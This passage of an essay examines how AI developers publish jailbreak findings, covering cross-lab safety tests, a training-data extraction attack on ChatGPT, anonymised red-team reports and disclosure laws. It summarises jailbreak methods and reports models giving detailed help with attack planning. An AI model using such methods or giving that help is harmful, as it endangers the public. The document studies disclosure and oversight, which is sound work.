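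The risk was limited, however, because Anthropic had not yet put the defence it was testing into its products, so a failure exposed no customers. Even so, the summary at the top of the company's post describes an earlier prototype as robust to thousands of hours of attacks and omits the universal jailbreak reported further down.

Willison criticized the earlier private test for counting a jailbreak only if it worked on all ten forbidden questions. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of them would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic partly met this objection in the public challenge by giving a figure for each question.

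### Tests that both companies agreed to

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, with each other's permission. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other could finish its tests. The results therefore reflect reduced protection, and a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app might have met more resistance.

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and disguised each in about 20 ways. It also told the models to act as maths tutors who must not reveal the answer, then tried to talk them into revealing it. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's half, had a Claude-based agent pose as users who wanted harmful help. They also ran 50 more open-ended automated investigations of each model to look for weaknesses.

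| Test | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disguised questions | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most | o3 and o4-mini resisted most; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often |
| OpenAI, maths tutor | Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it | o3 and o4-mini did very well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did less well |
| Anthropic, users seeking harmful help | Sonnet 4 was cautious; Opus 4 sometimes helped | o3 was cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped |
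| Anthropic, open-ended search | Somewhat more resistant | Somewhat less resistant; o3 did no better than Claude |

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results unfavorable to themselves. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They also reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct question. They found that Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though less fully.

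OpenAI's check of its own grader is better evidence of its motives. On the disguised questions, Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and decided that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader, which was more likely to misjudge Claude's answers. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to beat a competitor, it could have published the scores without checking them. Its summary still put Claude's weaker performance before the correction.

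The companies warned readers not to treat the results as an exact ranking. Anthropic used Claude as the judge, though usually without information identifying the model it was scoring. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues did not think this much affected the misuse results.

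Publication was also less damaging to the companies than it looks, because much of the bad news concerned models that already had successors. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks earlier and mentioned its improvements several times in the report, while Anthropic pointed to progress in Claude Opus 4.1. The companies showed each other their results before release to avoid misunderstandings, which is good practice but also gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording.

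OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wanted AI labs to do more joint safety testing. He argued that it matters more as AI becomes more consequential, in an interview summarised by OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company knows its own models best. They thought releasing test materials publicly would reach more developers.

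### A flaw in a competitor's product

Researchers at Google DeepMind have exposed a weakness in a competitor's model without an agreement between the companies. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported a way to make ChatGPT repeat text it had memorised from its training data. Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest worked at universities.

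Memorised text can include private information. ChatGPT had seemed to reveal almost no memorised text, which the researchers attributed to its training to behave like a helpful assistant. They bypassed that training and recovered more than 10,000 examples of memorised text for about $200. Their method resembles a jailbreak, though they used it to extract training data rather than harmful advice.

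The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Unlike Anthropic and Microsoft in 2024, they stated how long the affected company had to respond. They didn't explain why they took seven weeks to tell OpenAI, but it was slow work to check that the model's output came from training data, and they assembled nine terabytes of public text to do it. The fear that others will find a flaw independently was justified in this case. In early August, before the researchers had contacted OpenAI, several other people came across the same exploit without realising that the output was training data.

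As far as the researchers knew, the ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested, so that part of the paper reflected badly on OpenAI but not on Google, their employer. But they also used older methods to extract data from many freely available models and found that larger and more capable models leaked more, which was awkward for every company building large models, including Google.

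### What Google DeepMind reportedly held back

Google DeepMind may since have become less willing to approve such papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its publishing rules. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, current and former staff told the newspaper that management had delayed some papers for up to six months and stopped others entirely. Management blocked comparisons with competitors that put Gemini in a bad light. It also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, because Google DeepMind didn't want to appear "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that some of this research was about OpenAI's models.

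The company replied that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. It also defended the change as a balance between advancing AI research and protecting its competitive interests, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). As these outlets summarise the replies, the company did not deny in either one that it had blocked papers about competitors' flaws.

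The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some had a grievance, and one complained that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Still, several people describing the same policy are more convincing than one. Carlini, who co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier, though he didn't mention papers about competitors.

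If the staff's account is right, Google DeepMind held back research unfavorable to Gemini, which fits the charge of selective disclosure. But it also held back research unfavorable to OpenAI, which a company trying to look better than its competitors would have wanted to publish. Google DeepMind could still have told OpenAI about the flaw privately so that OpenAI could fix it, but customers would not have learned about it.

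### Why developers avoid naming competitors

Fear of retaliation could explain why a developer would suppress bad news about a competitor. Suppose four developers of equal size share a market. Company A publishes a jailbreak that works only on company B's model, and 3,000 customers leave B and split equally among the other three. A gains 1,000 customers. If B retaliates by publishing a jailbreak of A's model, A loses 3,000. With these invented numbers, A can expect a net gain in customers from publishing only if the chance of retaliation is below one in three.

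Competitors have less reason to retaliate when a developer publishes a jailbreak that also works on its own model, as Anthropic did with many-shot jailbreaking.

A competitor can also make testing harder by withdrawing access to its model. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). It accused OpenAI's engineers of using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5 in breach of its terms of service, which prohibit customers from reverse engineering Claude or using it to develop competing products. But OpenAI had also tested how Claude handled subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

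When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, both companies described safety testing of competitors' models as standard in the industry. Anthropic said OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI's Hannah Wong called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

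There is little reason to think that Anthropic was trying to suppress criticism. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI published its tests of Claude as planned, and Anthropic published its own half of the exchange. But the dispute shows that a developer who wants to test a competitor's model is in a weak position. Its own engineers may rely on that model, and the competitor decides which tests count as safety evaluations. The developer might reasonably hesitate to publish a damaging report if its engineers could lose access the following week.

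Open-weight models don't carry this risk, since their makers can't take back copies that people have downloaded. This may be one reason Microsoft could readily name the makers of all 15 models in its February 2026 report. Microsoft had a different advantage with the companies on its 2024 Skeleton Key list, because it was an important seller of some of their models.

### Leaving out the names

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by not saying whose models they broke. *Deceptive Delight*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a jailbreak that succeeded in about 65 per cent of 8,000 attempts on eight models, identified only as Model 1 to Model 8. Unit 42 explained that it couldn't test every model and didn't want to create a false impression of any provider. It had also switched off the models' content filters, so readers could easily have mistaken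 its figures for the failure rates of finished products.

Unit 42 also withheld names in other studies. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* covered another jailbreak, which Unit 42 tested on six unnamed models and published on 31 December 2024. When Unit 42 tested AI products on the web, it withheld their names for the same reason.

Anonymity makes it harder to use a report as an attack on a competitor, and it keeps attention on the technique. But it also keeps customers from learning how vulnerable the model they use is, which is the information they most need. Unit 42 published a separate success rate for each numbered model, so a bank could see that some were much weaker than others but not whether it was using one of them. The maker of the weakest model also escapes public pressure to improve it. A developer that anonymised its own model along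 with its competitors' would be hiding its own failures.

Unit 42 made an exception to anonymity for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, naming it in a report that described high success rates for three jailbreaks. Its usual reason for anonymity seems to apply here too, since naming one developer without testing all the others can suggest that its models are unusually weak. One defense of the exception is that the tested model was freely available, so anyone could check the results, and that many people were deciding whether to use a new product. A less flattering explanation that also fits Unit 42's choice is that a security company has more to lose by offending established American developers than a Chinese newcomer.

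### The missing denominator

Outsiders can count the jailbreaks a developer has published but not the ones it has found, so they can't tell what share it has published. The same ten candid reports could come from a company that found 12 jailbreaks and published 83 per cent of them, or from one that found 200 and published 5 per cent.

A low percentage doesn't prove dishonesty. Suppose that 20 of the 200 jailbreaks are severe and the company picks ten at random to publish. It has about a 34 per cent chance of picking no severe ones, so ten mild reports would be weak evidence that it was hiding something. If 100 of the 200 are severe, the chance of picking ten mild ones at random is less than one in a thousand, so someone almost certainly chose the reports because they were mild.

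Withholding the most severe jailbreaks could be responsible, since their details would help attackers most. A company protecting the public might publish the same reports as one protecting its reputation, but they would differ in whether they disclosed that worse jailbreaks existed.

The total also depends on what counts as a separate jailbreak. Many of the 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 might be small variations on one weakness. A developer could fully disclose that weakness in one report, yet appear to have withheld most of the jailbreaks if each variation were counted separately.

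In their account of the 2025 exchange, Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work on testing models for misalignment takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. They worried that this would leave blind spots. They didn't say how much of the work stayed private because it was embarrassing, and some of it was probably unfinished, repetitive or too dull to write up.

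Nasr and colleagues could extract only part of the training data a model had memorised, so they had to estimate the total. They considered a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. An ecologist catches N fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches K fish and finds that L of them have marks. The lake holds about N × K / L fish. If a developer has published 10 jailbreaks and outsiders working independently find 20, including 4 of the published ones, the same formula gives an estimated total of 50 jailbreaks.

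The method assumes that all the fish are equally easy to catch. Nasr and colleagues rejected the method because models repeat some memorised passages much more readily than others, which makes the estimate too low. It would probably be too low for jailbreaks as well, since the developer and the outsiders would both tend to find the easy ones. Even an accurate estimate would show only how many jailbreaks exist, while the charge of selective disclosure depends on how many the developer knew about.

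Publishing only the number of jailbreaks found would reward developers for not looking. A company that tests its models thoroughly and finds 200 would seem less safe, and less open, than one that hardly tests them and finds 12. Readers would also need to know how much effort went into the search, as they did for Anthropic's challenge, where participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of trying.

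## What evidence would separate a warning from safety-washing

Evidence helps show whether a jailbreak report is a warning or safety-washing only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. A developer's statement that it wants the flaw fixed doesn't help, because a company that cared only about its image would say the same. A developer's admission that its own fix failed may help, since such a company would more often leave that out.

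A reader starts with some odds that a report is a warning rather than safety-washing. The reader then multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing the evidence if the report is a warning, divided by the chance of seeing it if the report is safety-washing. If the two chances are equal, the odds don't change, however striking the evidence looks.

### Costly signals, cheap talk and silence

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can reveal what words can't. Employers don't know how productive an applicant will be. If studying is easier for productive people, a degree may be worth the effort only for them. Employers can then use degrees to pick out productive applicants, even if the course taught nothing useful.

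An embarrassing jailbreak report can be a costly signal in a similar way. Let c be what the report costs the developer, R what it gains in reputation, and W the value it puts on warning others. A developer that cares only about its image publishes when c is less than R. One that also wants to warn people publishes when c is less than R + W. Only reports in the range

R < c < R + W

separate the two. Suppose R is $3 million and W is $2 million. Both developers would publish a report that costs $1 million, and neither would publish one that costs $6 million. A report that costs $4 million would come only from the developer that wants to warn others. Embarrassment alone therefore proves little, and a developer that never publishes its most damaging findings may still be sincere about the others.

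Statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check are called cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the audience want nearly the same thing. Their standard example can be adapted to a jailbreak whose severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the developer knows the true figure, and it wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 lower.

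Readers who know this won't trust an exact figure. The developer can make only two believable claims, that the severity is below 0.7 or that it is above. Readers estimate an average severity of 0.35 after the lower claim and 0.85 after the higher one. If the true severity is 0.7, the developer would like readers to believe 0.6, which is halfway between those estimates. It therefore prefers the lower claim when the true severity is below 0.7 and the higher claim when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If it wants to understate severity by 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from its claims.

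Anthropic insisted that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor. The support from outside security specialists matters because readers would have had little reason to believe Anthropic if nobody else could have tested its claim.

Silence can also be evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies with good news will publish it, so readers should take silence as bad news. Suppose four developers' safeguards score 90, 70, 50 and 30 in a reliable test, and everyone knows that all four developers have run it. If all four stay silent, readers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Readers then assume that a silent developer scores 40, so the one with 50 publishes as well. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

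This argument fails when outsiders don't know what a company has found, as in the earlier example of 100 safeguards. Suppose each developer has only an even chance of having run the test, and only those that score 90 or 70 publish. Silent developers then average about 53, so a developer that scored 50 does better by keeping quiet. The same problem applies to jailbreaks, because outsiders seldom know how hard a developer has searched.

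*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarises work by the business professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, gives another reason for silence. A risk-averse company that doesn't know what its audience wants to hear may publish middling results and withhold extreme ones, whether good or bad. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. A developer with a severe jailbreak has a similarly divided audience, since researchers may admire the finding while officials consider restricting the model. Its silence could come from caution, without a wish to deceive.

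### Eight tests

| Test | What a warning predicts | What safety-washing predicts | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the publisher | The developer publishes even if it expects to lose more than it gains in reputation | It publishes only when the cost is small | Strong, but hard to measure |
| Own models included | It reports its own flaws as readily as others' | It includes its own models mainly when competitors share the flaw | Weak for shared flaws |
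| Failed fixes reported | It describes repairs that didn't work, to save others the effort | It describes mainly repairs that worked | Moderate |
| Claims checkable by others | It gives outsiders enough detail to repeat its tests | It makes claims that outsiders can't check | Moderate |
| Notice to affected firms | It gives them time to respond | It often gives notice too, because notice looks responsible | Weak |
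| Timing against launches and bills | It publishes when the work and any repairs are ready | It publishes when attention is most useful to it | Weak |
| Conduct when disclosure hurts | It keeps publishing | It delays, softens or stops | Strong |
| What was withheld | Mainly details that would help attackers | Mainly findings that would embarrass it | Strongest, but usually unknown |

Advance notice to competitors is a weak test because a developer could have many reasons to give it. The developer may hope to be warned in return, or its own customers may use the competitors' models. The length of the notice would be more useful, since a company that cared only about appearances could satisfy most readers with a week's notice.

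The timing of a jailbreak report is weak evidence of safety-washing because large developers launch products often and legislatures usually have some AI bill under discussion. Evidence that a developer had held back a finished report until the week of a launch would be much stronger.

The requirement that claims be publicly checkable needs an exception for dangerous material. A developer has a good reason not to publish a working method for extracting weapons instructions, but it can still let a government body repeat the jailbreak test in private.

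The last test addresses safety-washing directly, because only comparing what a developer published with what it withheld would show whether the developer looks safer than it is. The other tests are mainly about motive.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a report is equally likely to be a warning or safety-washing, then learns that it describes a failed fix and links to the publisher's own product. The probabilities below are invented.

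| Evidence | Probability if a warning | Probability if safety-washing | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a failed fix | 0.7 | 0.3 | Multiplied by 2.33 |
| Links to a product | 0.5 | 0.9 | Multiplied by 0.56 |

The failed fix alone raises the odds of a warning to 2.33 to 1, or 70 per cent. The product link then lowers them to about 1.3 to 1, or 56 per cent, so two apparently strong pieces of evidence together barely change the reader's estimate.

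The result also depends on the guesses. It rises from 56 to 66 per cent if product links appear in 80 per cent of warnings and 95 per cent of the other reports, as in the earlier example about sales.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the clues are independent, but clues in the same report are often related. A frank researcher who describes a failed fix will probably also call the results preliminary. If the two admissions always came together, the second would add nothing, but a reader who treated them as independent would raise the probability of a warning from 70 to 84 per cent. The second clue should instead be judged by how likely it is given the first. If 90 per cent of warnings that report a failed fix also call their results preliminary, compared with 80 per cent of such safety-washing reports, the probability rises only from 70 to 72 per cent.

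The calculation assumes that a publication is either a warning or safety-washing, but a company may want both to warn others and to improve its image. Suppose a reader adds mixed motives as a third possibility and starts with a one in three chance for each. If a company with mixed motives would report a failed fix 60 per cent of the time, the admission leaves a 44 per cent chance of a pure warning, 38 per cent of mixed motives and 19 per cent of pure safety-washing. The admission makes pure safety-washing much less likely but barely helps the reader tell a pure warning from mixed motives.

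When a company has mixed motives, it is more useful to apply the decisive-motive test, which is whether the company would have published the same report without any benefit to its reputation. If the report admits that a fix failed, and the company could easily have left out this unflattering detail, concern for its image probably didn't decide that part of the text. That concern may still have decided whether to publish at all.

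### The four cases

| Test | Many-shot jailbreaking | Crescendo | Skeleton Key | 2025 exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the publisher | Showed a flaw in Claude and gave competitors a defence; amount unknown | Admitted that its own filter had failed; amount unknown | Apparently low | Bad results for both companies, many on models that had successors |
| Own models included | Yes | Copilot needed an update | Copilot needed an update; all listed models came from other companies | Yes |
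| Failed fixes reported | Yes | Yes | None | Doesn't apply |
| Claims checkable by others | Yes | Largely | Partly | Partly |
| Notice to affected firms | Yes; length unknown | Yes; length unknown | Yes; length unknown | Yes, by agreement |
| Timing against launches and bills | Soon after Claude 3; link to any bill unknown | Two weeks after a product launch; link to any bill unknown | Seven weeks after a product launch; link to any bill unknown | A few weeks after GPT-5; link to any bill unknown |
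| Conduct when disclosure hurts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Both published after a dispute over access |
| What was withheld | Unknown | Mostly unknown | Filter's success rate; otherwise mostly unknown | Unknown |

The many-shot report does best on the tests that outsiders can apply. Besides reporting the failed fix, Anthropic admitted that it could have prevented the jailbreak entirely by limiting how much text Claude accepts, but didn't want to because customers benefit from long inputs. A company worried about its image would have had good reason to leave this out, since it showed that Anthropic had put usefulness ahead of a complete fix. A critic could cite the same admission as evidence that developers publish papers instead of acting more safely.

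Publishing the jailbreak harmed Anthropic less than it might have, because the charts in its post show Claude 2.0 failing and the company had already released the Claude 3 models. Competitors' models had the same flaw, so including Claude is weak evidence of sincerity. The claims were easier to test because the full paper was peer reviewed and other researchers later ran the attack on models they chose.

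With the worked example's invented figures, the failed fix gives the many-shot report a 70 per cent chance of being a warning. The lack of a product link should not raise that chance, because Anthropic had no filter for other companies' models that it could have advertised.

Crescendo matches the example exactly, with a failed fix and a product link, and comes out at 56 per cent. Outsiders could examine the attack through its research paper, but they couldn't check everything in Microsoft's post. Microsoft wrote that the vendors it had contacted were "focused on protecting their respective platforms", but it didn't name them or give any dates. It also left out the weaknesses that Mindgard says it had already reported in Microsoft's filter.

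Skeleton Key has a lower chance of being a warning, only 19 per cent, because it has a product link and reports no failed fix. But Microsoft may have had no failed fix to report, in which case the omission shouldn't count as evidence and the chance rises to 36 per cent. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the difference between them depends entirely on one unknown fact about Microsoft's research.

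Readers could partly check Microsoft's claims about Skeleton Key. Microsoft named the model versions it tested, gave the months of the tests, and added the attack to its free testing tool. But Microsoft did not say how many requests it tried on each model, so a reader who repeated the test and got a refusal couldn't tell whether the original claim was exaggerated.

The worked example doesn't apply to the 2025 exchange, because neither company was testing a repair or selling a filter. Results that favoured the competitor are better evidence there. OpenAI reported that Claude did better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them. OpenAI noted that this was to be expected, since testers had designed the attacks against its own models, but a company that wanted only to look good could have dropped the test.

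Others can check some of the exchange, since Bowman and colleagues were releasing several of Anthropic's testing tools for other developers to use. But Anthropic had run only a selection of its internal tests on OpenAI's models, and choosing which tests to run left room for either company to avoid unflattering subjects.

Publishing the results would be a much stronger sign of sincerity if Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to it before seeing them, because they couldn't have backed out if they had done badly. It is not known whether they made such a commitment. Anthropic did make one for its public jailbreak challenge earlier that year.

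### Records that would decide more

A register of every jailbreak a developer finds would settle much of the argument about selective disclosure. It would need to record each jailbreak's severity, when it was found and whether the developer published it, along with how many hours testers spent looking. Publishing only the totals would let readers see whether the developer had found worse flaws than it disclosed, without helping attackers.

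Readers would also need to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published in 2025, argued that developers should report both a model's dangerous abilities without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. Most reported only one or the other. In FAR.AI's own tests, GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 per cent of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55 per cent correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other two with fewer than 15 per cent. The chemistry scores alone would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, while the compliance rates alone would hide that o1 could do more harm than Claude 3.5 Sonnet if somebody got past its safeguards.

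FAR.AI had no access to models without safeguards, so it used a public set of questions as a substitute. It also tests models for developers and would benefit if developers had to report more. Neither point weakens the argument that one figure can hide information that the other would show.

Records of which papers managers approved and refused would reveal more about motive than the papers would. Suppose researchers at one developer ask to publish 20 jailbreaks, ten embarrassing but harmless and ten dangerous but not embarrassing. If managers refuse eight of the dangerous ones and two of the embarrassing ones, they are mainly protecting the public. If those numbers are reversed, they are mainly protecting the company. The staff accounts of Google DeepMind's policy suggest what such records might contain, but they don't give the number of refusals or the share made for safety reasons.

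Dates would help explain why a company published when it did. If a developer told competitors about a flaw within days of finding it and published after they had fixed it, the developer probably wanted to warn them. If the developer kept the flaw secret for a year and published a week after an outsider reported it, the developer more likely feared exposure.

Internal emails could show which argument persuaded the managers who approved a report. But a marketing manager's remark that a report will be good publicity doesn't prove that the company published it for that reason. An email in which a manager refused to approve the report until it included a product link would be much better evidence, because it would show that the sales motive had changed the report.

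### What the new laws require

California and Illinois have passed laws that could make some of these records public, but neither requires a developer to publish how many jailbreaks it has found or which reports it has withheld.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its rules to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but they can comply without mentioning any particular jailbreak.

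The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An incident qualifies only if it involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has misused it doesn't qualify. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027.

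The rule that comes closest to banning safety-washing forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The rule might cover a company that boasted about one safeguard against biological weapons while hiding that another had failed. It probably wouldn't cover a company that said nothing about either.

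Developers may redact documents the law requires them to publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the redacted material for five years, which would preserve evidence for a later investigation. These requirements don't apply to voluntary blog posts, where most of these jailbreak reports appear.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act as relying on what developers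 report about themselves.

Illinois added an audit requirement in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

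Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published.

The audit may indirectly cover unpublished jailbreaks. It applies to the whole section of the Act on frameworks, which includes a ban, like California's, on misleading statements. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking a developer's public claims about its safeguards requires seeing the internal tests behind them. This isn't explicit in the Act, and a developer might dispute it. Either way, the audit would not cover jailbreaks that have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

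Even if an auditor sees the jailbreaks, the public may learn little about them. The developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, but the unredacted report is exempt from public-records requests. The auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, not whether its publications gave a fair picture of its failures.

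Neither law requires companies to publish their emails, which are more likely to come out in a lawsuit. In both states, only the attorney general can sue over a misleading statement, so a competitor or customer can't sue under that rule to get documents.

In California, staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general about a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee sues and shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This is much like the decisive-motive test, except that the company bears the burden of proof and its emails could become evidence. The law protects disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. A researcher whose manager blocked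 an embarrassing paper about a minor jailbreak would probably have no claim.
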